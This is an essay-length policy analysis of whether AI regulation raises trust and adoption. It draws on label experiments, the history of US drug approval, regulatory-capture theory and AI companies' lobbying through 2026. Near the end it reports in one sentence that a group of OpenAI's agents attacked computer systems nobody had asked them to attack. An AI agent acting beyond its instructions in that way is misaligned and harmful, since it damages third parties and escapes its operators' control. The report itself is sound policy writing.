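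Another group read only that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights applied to AI. Their planned use of AI fell at least as much as that of the managers who read about the proposed Act, although their legal position hadn't changed. This suggests that the experiment partly measured the effect of getting managers to think about legal risk. Lee and colleagues suggest that managers were uncertain how existing laws applied to AI. If that is right, a clear rule might discourage companies less than vague liability does, but the experiment didn't test this.

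Reading about regulation also changed how managers would use their AI budgets. Those who read about the general Act planned to put three percentage points more of the budget into developing an AI strategy, mainly by spending less on training employees and buying AI software. None of the texts significantly changed the total budget in the full sample. Managers who read about regulation rated safety as more important. The journal version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), presents these results as a trade-off between ethical awareness and adoption.

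The results don't contradict the trust explanation, because nobody asked the managers' customers whether the rules would make them more willing to use the AI. The customers' response could outweigh the managers'. Suppose that half of a company's customers are willing to use its AI services, and that a general rule cuts the number of services by 16%. Total use would stay the same if the rule raised the share of willing customers to about 60%. The gap that Brandimarte and colleagues reported between the EU and Hong Kong is about as large as that increase, but the gap between the EU and the United States is less than half as large. On these rough figures, a general rule could easily leave AI use no higher than before.

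The managers were describing hypothetical plans in 2019, when far fewer companies used AI. Lee and colleagues also review earlier research on privacy rules. That research mostly found that government requirements slowed the adoption of technology, although too little protection can make consumers reluctant to take part in a market.

### When choosing well is worth money

Erlei and colleagues paid 330 people for correct answers in a simulated market for AI. Participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed signs of cancer. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

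Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems also scored high. Six of the ten systems were bad, so someone who picked one at random could expect a right answer 45% of the time, worse than deciding alone. Someone who picked at random from the high scorers, four good systems and two bad ones, could expect a right answer 65% of the time. A person who reasoned this way would avoid AI without the label and use it with the label, as Akerlof's theory suggests.

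The label had no significant effect on how often participants used AI, but it helped them avoid bad systems.

| Bad systems among the ten | Decisions handed to AI, both groups | Share of these handed to a bad system, without label | Share handed to a bad system, with label | Extra coins earned per ten decisions with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 48% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 24 |
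| 9 | 33% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 8 (not significant) |

A correct answer earned 30 coins, so with three bad systems the label was worth about one more correct answer in every ten. People benefited more from AI without using it more. For an optimist who cares about how much of AI's potential benefit is realised, this is as good as an increase in use. The trust explanation may therefore put too much weight on adoption. A rule that steers people to better products can be worth having even if they trust AI no more than before.

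Complete information did increase use. Another group saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify with certainty the one good system among nine bad ones. They handed 58% of their decisions to AI, compared with 33% among people who faced nine bad systems with partial information or none. Yet they made the other 42% of decisions themselves, even though the good system was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence and a wish to stay in control may explain this. A rule about AI quality would not change either of these.

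The market was artificial, and participants had no reason to doubt the labels. Real companies could choose favourable tests or lobby for a lenient standard, and real users might not look at the label. The experiment therefore shows what accurate disclosure can do if people notice and believe it.

### Trust that the technology has not earned

Rules can also do harm by raising trust in bad products. Researchers distinguish undertrust, which leads people to avoid a system that would help them, from overtrust, which leads them to rely on one that fails. A good rule brings people's trust closer to the level the system's performance justifies, which sometimes means lowering it.

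Suppose certification is free in the earlier market, which has equal numbers of good and bad tools, but half of the bad tools pass. A third of the certified tools are then bad. Employers who know this will pay up to about 73, the average value of a certified tool, which still covers the cost of a good one. Employers who believe the certificate is perfect will pay up to 100, and a third of them will get a tool worth 20. More tools are sold, but the employers who get bad tools because they trusted the certificate too much can lose as much as 80 each.

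Some label experiments show how easily this could happen. MyJob was fictional, so de Almeida and colleagues' participants had no evidence of its quality beyond the label and a short explanation of it. Their trust rose further when the label also listed principles such as those in the EU's ethical guidelines, though they had learned nothing about how often the system made mistakes.

The choice of words alone may have a similar effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars, then asked them to judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" didn't significantly change how people judged the scenarios, but it made them see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

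People may also become less careful with a certified system. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before people used the system, certification raised their average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and slightly lowered their vigilance. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered much more than the certificate. Systems that performed badly disappointed people more if they were certified, and that disappointment reduced trust. But when the system was unreliable, certification helped people follow its correct advice more often.

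Websites have displayed trust seals for much longer than AI products have. In an experiment with 757 people, *Why So Skeptical?* found that consumers who were sceptical of web seals trusted the provider less and felt less protected. If people became sceptical of AI certificates too, a weak certification rule could increase use for a few years and then make it harder for companies with good products to prove their quality. Optimists who want AI's benefits to last therefore have more reason to support rules that keep bad products off the market than rules that only reassure buyers.

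## Did strict drug regulation build the market for medicines?

Experiments on labels and laws last a few minutes, but American drug law has had more than a century to change which medicines companies sell and what doctors and patients believe about them. The trust explanation also fits medicines unusually well, because patients can seldom tell whether a treatment works.

### Who wanted each law

In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after inhaling carbolic acid fumes from its product for two weeks. A Mrs Carlill used it for two weeks, caught influenza and won the money in court. Katz (2007), in *Pharmaceutical Lemons*, describes the case as typical of British and American medicine at the time, when most products did not work and many made patients worse.

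Congress passed the first general federal law on food and drugs, the Pure Food and Drugs Act, in 1906. It banned interstate trade in adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs but did not require companies to test anything. Farmers, food processors, doctors, women's clubs and journalists had all campaigned for it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Historians disagree over whether large food manufacturers also wanted it to use against smaller local rivals, according to the economist Marc Law. The Act did little to control medicines. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that claims to cure disease were matters of opinion, and a 1912 amendment covered such claims only if the government could prove intent to defraud.

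In the early 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking for stronger powers, but makers of patent medicines, the branded remedies of the time, persuaded allies in Congress to block them. In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 people. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

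The next expansion of drug regulation began with complaints about drug prices, which by the late 1950s were straining household budgets (Wilkening 2019, *The price of pills*). Senator Estes Kefauver's reform bill was failing in 1962 when his subcommittee leaked to the Washington Post that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects in thousands of European babies. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments three months later, as a former FDA official recounts in the magazine Asterisk.

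The amendments mainly added a requirement to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide's problem was safety, and Kelsey had held it back under the 1938 law. The Cato Institute (2024), which favours limited government, cites two drug researchers who believed the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the American market.

Drug companies fought the Kefauver-Harris bill in 1962, so even if approval rules helped the industry, its leaders did not see them that way at the time. The Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes* includes testimony from Eugene Beesley, chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, who told a House committee that cautious regulators could have caused many deaths by blocking penicillin twenty years earlier. Theodore Klumpp, a board member of the association and former FDA medical director, thought it should be enough for qualified clinicians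 to find that a drug worked. The president of a cosmetics company complained that such laws helped large firms and hurt small ones.

### How approval could create demand

Under the 1938 law, a drug was approved automatically unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug. They must first submit animal test results and a plan for human trials, then provide scientific evidence that the drug is safe and effective. FDA officials also divided trials into three phases and insisted on randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, so that a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug.

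Political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Confidence Games* (2010) that regulation, besides removing dangerous products, helps make markets possible by giving buyers reason to trust what they buy. His history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, traces how the agency won the authority to set the standards by which doctors and companies judge a drug.

Katz explains the demand side with the theory of hidden quality. People can judge a painkiller by whether their headache stops. They can't judge a drug meant to prevent heart attacks from their own experience, because some people who take it will have one anyway and many who don't take it won't. Only a study of many patients can show whether it works. Katz notes that before the late 1930s most effective medicines relieved common symptoms. The theory predicts this, since buyers could tell for themselves that those medicines worked.

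Katz thinks the other ways companies can signal quality work poorly for drugs. A warranty is hard to enforce when nobody can tell whether the medicine or the illness caused the result. A private certifier depends on fees from the companies it judges and can't stop others from selling uncertified products. The state can bar cheats from the market and imprison them. Many sellers of fake medicines write "FDA APPROVED" in their spam emails, so they evidently think approval has value.

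*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how approval could increase the use of products even if it hardly improved them. In the model, a company knows slightly more about its drug than the regulator does, but neither knows how good it is. Before applying for approval, the company can pay for tests whose results are public. It tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator demands a higher standard than the company would choose.

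Suppose a company's private evidence about its drug is equivalent to ten earlier tests, of which either four or three succeeded. The expected success rate is then 40% or 30%. The regulator requires 41%, so the company can't sell either drug without new evidence. One more success would raise the better drug to 5 out of 11, or 45%. The weaker drug would reach only 4 out of 11 after one success, and would need a second to reach 5 out of 12, or 42%. Requiring this evidence reduces patients' uncertainty about the drugs on sale. Because switching from a bad drug is costly, more patients are then willing to start treatment, and those who do are quicker to change to something better.

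The model has only one company at the regulatory stage and leaves out many of the costs of approval, so Carpenter and colleagues do not claim it is enough to justify an agency like the FDA. Carpenter also wrote that the model would be supported if use rose after a government introduced such rules. In his 2009 slides, *Approval Regulation*, he cited evidence of a rise for food and licensed occupations, but wrote that it was "too early to say" for medicines. In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2010), he still called the claim that testing requirements make the market more trustworthy "my hypothesis".

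Carpenter's best historical case is a review of older drugs in the 1960s and 1970s, after which the FDA removed hundreds of products that lacked proof of effectiveness. He suggests that this cleared the way for much better antidepressants about ten years later, though advances in chemistry could also explain the timing. When New Jersey's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, stopped paying for 12 categories of these drugs, total drug use among its patients did not measurably fall, and prescription rates rose. The rise is consistent with Carpenter's argument, but it doesn't show that doctors or patients had become more confident in the remaining medicines.

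### New drugs after 1962

The most influential evidence against strict approval is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. Far fewer new drugs appeared after 1962 than he predicted from that relationship, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the 1962 amendments.

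Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, give the figures below for new chemical entities (compounds not previously sold in the United States). The last column, calculated from their figures, shows estimated total sales of drugs marketed to doctors in the final year of each period, not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | New drugs | Average yearly sales per new drug in its first three years | Share of all drug sales | Implied total drug sales |
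|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | $1.7 million | 20.0% | $2.0 billion |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | $2.7 million | 8.6% | $2.9 billion |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | $3.2 million | 5.5% | $4.4 billion |

The number of new drugs fell by two-thirds in a decade. The cost of developing a drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. The share of compounds that failed after entering human trials rose from about two-thirds in the 1950s to more than nine in ten by the 1970s.

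Peltzman also found little gain in quality. Ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. This seems hard to reconcile with the FDA's removal of hundreds of ineffective products, but part of the explanation is that many of those were fixed combinations of existing drugs, which do not count as new compounds. Bad products may have been much more common among old remedies than among new compounds.

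In a larger 1974 study, Peltzman calculated that a two-year delay to important treatments for heart disease and cancer would cost several billion dollars and lead to more than 100,000 deaths. Estimates like this quantify the harm behind Andreessen's argument against delay.

### What Peltzman's critics disputed

Because Peltzman's model contained only demand, anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Grabowski and colleagues list several other possible causes. The rapid discoveries of the 1950s may have used up the easiest opportunities. Better toxicology may have led companies to run longer and costlier tests even without the law. Thalidomide itself may have made doctors slower to prescribe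 new drugs and companies more afraid of selling them.

Another problem is that, according to the economist Peter Temin, much of the decline came before the amendments could have taken effect. A 1981 study by Steven Wiggins nevertheless found that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs. Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, because British companies resembled American ones but worked under very different rules. They concluded that the amendments were the main cause of the American decline, but not the only one.

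Carpenter objects more generally, in *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, that companies do not abandon drug projects at random, so the number abandoned after a regulatory decision does not show how many useful medicines patients lost. This weakens precise estimates of lives lost more than it weakens the finding that fewer new drugs appeared.

Peltzman had considered in a footnote whether approval might increase demand. He reasoned that if the amendments provided information buyers valued, the price they would pay for new drugs would rise by more than the cost of compliance, and companies would produce more new drugs. Companies produced fewer, so he dismissed the idea. Katz replies that the decline did not last. Approvals averaged 18.5 a year in the 1980s, up 35%, and 27.4 a year in the 1990s. The recovery shows that strict approval was compatible with a productive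 industry, but not that approval helped, because companies had learned to work with the rules and biology had advanced.

The sales figures in the table are inconclusive. Total drug sales more than doubled between 1961 and 1971, and average sales per new drug rose by over 80%, as they might if approval made doctors more confident. But combined yearly sales of the new drugs fell from about $407 million to $242 million. The growth in total sales is also weak evidence of greater trust, because prices rose over the decade and new public insurance programmes began paying for care in the mid-1960s.

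Katz and Peltzman are partly answering different questions. Peltzman measured the effect of requiring proof of effectiveness in a system that already checked safety. Katz compares a market with drug approval to one with little or no regulation, as in the 1890s. Regulation could have raised the share of medicine's potential benefits that was realised over the whole century, even if the 1962 amendments alone reduced it. Someone who expects a lot from a technology could reasonably want an approval system and oppose making it stricter.

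### The drug lag and the push for speed

By the mid-1970s critics were complaining of a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached patients in Europe before patients in the United States. The most effective pressure for speed came from people with cancer and AIDS, who in the 1980s demanded quicker access to experimental treatments. They had more to gain from new drugs than anyone and wanted looser rules, because a delay of several years could deprive them of the entire benefit. The FDA let some patients use unapproved drugs and accepted fewer trials or measures of benefit that were available sooner, such as a laboratory result in place of evidence of longer survival.

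In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees to pay for quicker reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. According to Asterisk, the lag has since disappeared, and in recent years the FDA has been the world's fastest reviewer of drugs.

Deadlines that sped up drug review may also have led to more safety problems after approval. Carpenter led a study that found this link, but FDA staff disputed it. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports his view that the system's flaws come from laws meant to balance safety against prompt approval, not only from greedy companies or inept officials.

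Approval alone doesn't guarantee demand. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced a protein in the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had found the evidence of benefit to patients unconvincing. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and the manufacturer, Biogen, stopped selling it in 2024. The case fits the claim that approval increases sales only when doctors and insurers believe the evidence behind it, though the drug's high price and side effects also discouraged use.

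Later safety warnings give a cleaner measure of how information from a regulator affects use. Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018) found that when the FDA changed a drug's safety label, demand for the drug fell by 16.9% within two years. After they accounted for doctors switching patients to other drugs and for competitors' responses, the fall was 5.1%, which represents people who left the market altogether. Doctors and patients do respond to what the FDA tells them, but in this case honest information reduced total use.

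Loosening some rules has brought clear gains. *Peltzman Revisited* examines the easing of barriers to generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing medicines) after 2017. More manufacturers entered the market, prices fell, and the benefits to consumers more than offset a loss of innovation. Accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought even larger net benefits. But according to the same paper, people may use unsafe or ineffective substitutes before a proper treatment is approved, a harm that a simple count of delayed drugs leaves out. Public scepticism of the FDA also grew after the vaccines' success, so trust can fall even when a policy brings large benefits.

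### Trusting the regulator more than the industry

In a 2000 Pew Research Center survey that Katz cites, more than 80% of Americans viewed the FDA favourably, over twice the rating of the government as a whole. But the share who said the agency did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006. In 2004 the painkiller Vioxx had turned out to cause heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA had been slow to act. Trust in the drug industry fell even further, according to research Katz cites.

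Greater confidence in the regulator than in the sellers is the pattern that best fits the trust explanation. But these surveys asked people to rate institutions, not to say how much they expected from medicines or how strict approval should be. So they can't show whether the most hopeful patients wanted more rules, and the AIDS campaigners are evidence that some did not.

Regulatory approval that a company once resisted can become part of what it sells, and drug companies seem to value approval more than their 1962 testimony would suggest. They have lobbied successfully for longer patents to make up for the time that testing takes, but Katz thinks they might choose approval with a shorter patent over a longer patent without approval. Recent staff cuts and overruled decisions at the FDA have worried even some pharmaceutical companies, according to Asterisk.

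### Where medicines differ from AI

A medicine is a fixed compound, so once a trial shows that it lowers blood pressure, the next batch should do the same. An AI company may change its model every few months, and people use the same model for tasks as different as planning a holiday and interpreting a medical scan. A regulator can ask whether a drug treats a particular disease better than a placebo, but no single trial could show that a general-purpose AI system "works".

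Approval can also increase the use of medicines without making patients more trusting, because patients can get many drugs only through a doctor and insurers decide which drugs to pay for. Most people can open a chatbot without asking a professional or an insurer, so an approval rule for AI would depend much more on changing users' own beliefs.

Patents also give a drug company years of exclusive sales in which to recover the cost of trials. Katz cites an argument by the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg that vitamin makers, who usually have no such protection, might leave the market if they had to run the same trials. An AI developer whose rivals can match its product within months might also struggle to pay for long tests.

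Carpenter was cautious even about extending the drug model to finance, where the law professor Elizabeth Warren had proposed a safety commission for products such as mortgages and credit cards. In his slides, he wrote "I Don't Know" in answer to whether the model could work there. He thought a ten-year trial process would be unnecessary and suggested warning labels, with more data required for newer and riskier products.

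Katz's distinction between products that people can judge and those they can't is a better guide to AI than the drug system as a whole. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email can see whether the result is any good, but a job applicant rejected by an AI system can't see whether it treated them fairly, and a patient may never learn that an AI tool missed a tumour. Independent testing could add the most trust in cases like the last two, where people can learn least from experience.

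## Do established AI companies want rules because rules hold back rivals?

Drug companies fought the approval rules of 1962 and later did well under them. Several AI companies, by contrast, have asked for binding rules while Congress was slow to write any. Critics suspect these companies expect the rules to hurt competitors more than themselves. If so, this would explain why some people who run AI companies are optimistic about AI and also support regulating it.

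### How a company can profit from a rule that binds it

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. By 1971, for example, the federal aviation regulator had admitted no new trunk airlines since 1938.

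Companies can also use rules against another industry. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to loads of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Stigler thought a direct, informed vote would defeat most favours of this kind. But few voters find it worth their time to learn about a rule on truck weights, so they leave such matters to representatives.

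People now call this regulatory capture, which the foreign policy experts in Brandt and Segal's survey feared from AI labs. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Critics think he claimed too much. According to an article in ProMarket, his phrase "as a rule" is perhaps the most obvious weakness of the argument.

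*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the milder view of Sam Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug amendments. He argues that rules that improve health or safety overall can still weaken competition, because large companies bear the costs more easily. His examples are drug approval and the American bank rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks closed. On this view, a company can gain from a rule it never sought, so its gain is not evidence that it wanted the rule.

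In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman explained why a dominant company might want its competitors to face higher costs. Raising their costs requires no initial loss, whereas selling at a loss to drive them out is expensive and may fail. It also works even if they survive, because they then produce less and the dominant company can charge more. A compulsory product standard, for example, might exclude rivals at almost no cost to a dominant company that already meets it.

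In their model, a dominant company faces many small rivals that accept the market price. If a rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC, and the dominant company keeps its own output the same, the price rises by:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)·εₛ))

Here σ is the dominant company's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small rivals' output responds to the price. The dominant company profits from the rule if the price increase, Δp, is larger than the increase in its own average cost. Suppose σ is 60%, ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 1. A rule that adds a dollar per unit to the rivals' costs then raises the price by 44 cents, so the dominant company still gains if its own average cost rises by 30 cents. But if it has 90% of the market, its rivals are too small to affect the price much. The price rises by only 17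 cents, and the same rule loses the company money.

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for a federal council. He expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares these companies to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because the closures brought them customers. Baptists supported the same laws on moral grounds.

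Yandle's comparison allows for support that is both sincere and self-interested, even within one company. So evidence that a company would profit from a rule does not show that its safety arguments are insincere or that the rule is bad. The details of a proposal are better evidence. For example, a bootlegger would want strict closing hours for bars but no extra police to catch illegal sellers.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

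The formula covers costs that rise with each unit sold. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that early theory concentrated on these variable costs. But much of the cost of testing and reporting on an AI model is fixed, and a fixed cost hurts rivals mainly by driving them out of the market or discouraging them from entering.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and reports, however many customers it has. Suppose also that each customer brings in $30 a year more than they cost to serve.

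| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Yearly profit before the rule | $3,000 million | $15 million |
| Cost of the rule per customer | $0.20 | $40 |
| Yearly profit after the rule | $2,980 million | −$5 million |

The small developer closes. If all its customers move to the large developer, they bring in $15 million, $5 million less than the rule costs it. If there are ten such small developers and half of their customers move, the large developer gains $75 million and comes out $55 million ahead. It therefore benefits only if more than about 667,000 customers move to it from competitors that the rule drives out. The rule does not hold back another large developer, which pays its own $20 million and stays in the market.

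Now suppose the law exempts developers with fewer than a million customers. The small ones survive, and the large one pays $20 million without losing them as rivals. The exemption could still protect it from a growing challenger, though. A developer earns about $30 million a year just below the threshold but only $10 million just above it. It would need about 1.67 million customers to earn $30 million again, so it might choose to stay below the threshold.

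### Europe's data protection law

Researchers have measured this kind of effect under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors process visitors' data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, while appearing to browse from France, and recorded each site's vendors.

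One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because of Google and Facebook. Among advertising vendors, use fell by 24% and concentration rose by about 25%.

Vendor concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that it resulted from websites' choices rather than users'. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors for their better products or lower legal risk. If so, a small vendor can lose business even when it can afford to comply.

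The 17% is a change in shares, not in revenue. If a site with five vendors drops a small one, Google's share of that site's vendors rises from 20% to 25% without Google selling anything more. The researchers did not observe prices either.

By the end of 2018, the overall drop in vendor use and the overall rise in concentration had disappeared. They remained only in advertising, where use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. Regulators issued no fines in this market until late 2020, so websites had little reason to stay strict. But vendor use had been growing for years, and that growth could have hidden a lasting effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 publishers, some covered by the law and some not, over 32 months. Trackers, the software that collects users' data, became more common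 in both groups, but publishers under the GDPR ended up with about four fewer each (15%) than they would otherwise have had. This supports a lasting effect on the use of trackers, but it does not show that the rise in concentration lasted.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined visits to 5,790 websites and also found the most negative effects among those with little traffic.

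The GDPR is good evidence that a general rule can favour large companies, at least for a while, but it doesn't show that Google or Facebook wanted the law, or why companies ask for rules. The French regulator later fined Google €100 million and then €150 million, and Facebook €60 million, over their use of cookies.

### What AI companies said and what they lobbied for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Licensing directly controls who can enter a market. Altman also said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use.

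OpenAI was less welcoming of an actual law. Later that month Altman said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. That would have left more of the duties to companies using them for sensitive purposes, such as hiring. Strict duties on general-purpose models would also have burdened smaller developers, so a company that mainly wanted to hold back rivals had some reason to accept those duties. OpenAI's lobbying looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid costs.

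The companies have since disagreed over several measures.

| Measure | Whom it mainly affected | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California safety bill (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| Proposed ban on state AI laws (2025) | State governments | Had asked for protection from state laws | Opposed it |
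| SB 53, a California transparency law (2025) | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Preferred national rules | Supported it |
| Slower development and binding national rules (September 2026) | Companies with the most advanced models | Supported them | Supported them |

Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Anthropic, which gave the bill qualified support, was then much smaller than OpenAI or Google. A fixed cost would have been a greater burden for Anthropic than for them, so its support is hard to explain as an attempt to raise their costs.

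Political spending also suggests that the industry is divided. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers. Anthropic supported that law and helped fund the network opposing Leading the Future. If such rules benefited established companies as a class, OpenAI's president and Anthropic would have little reason to fund opposite sides.

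### One national rule or many state rules

A company may also support a federal law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, to avoid having to follow many different state laws. This motive differs from wanting to raise rivals' costs, and the two can conflict.

Suppose 20 states each require a different report that costs $3 million a year, or $60 million in total, while one national rule would cost $20 million. A developer with 1.5 million customers and a yearly profit of $45 million could survive the national rule but not the state rules. The large developer in the earlier example would save $40 million under the national rule, but it could gain up to $90 million from the customers of two such competitors if the state rules forced them to close. A company that wants to hold back rivals might therefore prefer separate state laws, while a small company might ask for a single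 national standard.

The national rule may also be weaker than the state rules it replaces. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from hundreds of state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Later that year the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in their place, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Someone who wants to override state laws on those terms wants less regulation, even if they describe it as support for a national framework.

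By 2026 the proposals offered more in exchange. The Senate draft, for example, combined a duty of care with an override of state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still rejected broad pre-emption. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This gives up much of what a company would gain from uniform rules. Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, agreed with him on both points. OpenAI had also shifted its position by September 2026, when it called for compulsory national safety requirements and said it would continue to support some state legislation.

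### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei began with an essay. Musk replied "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening.

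In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

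Others in the industry disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, since it faced "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. President Trump called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026).

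David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the writer Dave Karpf was suspicious for a different reason, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his own newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. Sacks thought the companies' self-interest was a reason to distrust calls for regulation, while Karpf thought it was a reason for the government to regulate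 the companies more firmly than they proposed.

Anthropic has since met part of Sacks's challenge. It gave outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. On 30 November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build the next, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A company that wanted only to burden competitors would not normally accept such restrictions first.

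The delay was a limited sacrifice, however. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading isn't enough to explain the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a heavy loss. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

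### The companies' own reasons

Amodei is optimistic about AI. He expects that it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for strict rules on the most powerful AI models but quicker approval for medicines developed with AI's help. He would require outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, and would let the government block a model that failed.

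Like Andreessen, he also accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and he gives this as a reason why Anthropic preferred disclosure rules to detailed safety laws before the risks were clear. Someone who expects rules to prevent great harm from AI models but to delay great benefits from medicines can reasonably want stricter rules for AI and looser ones for medicines.

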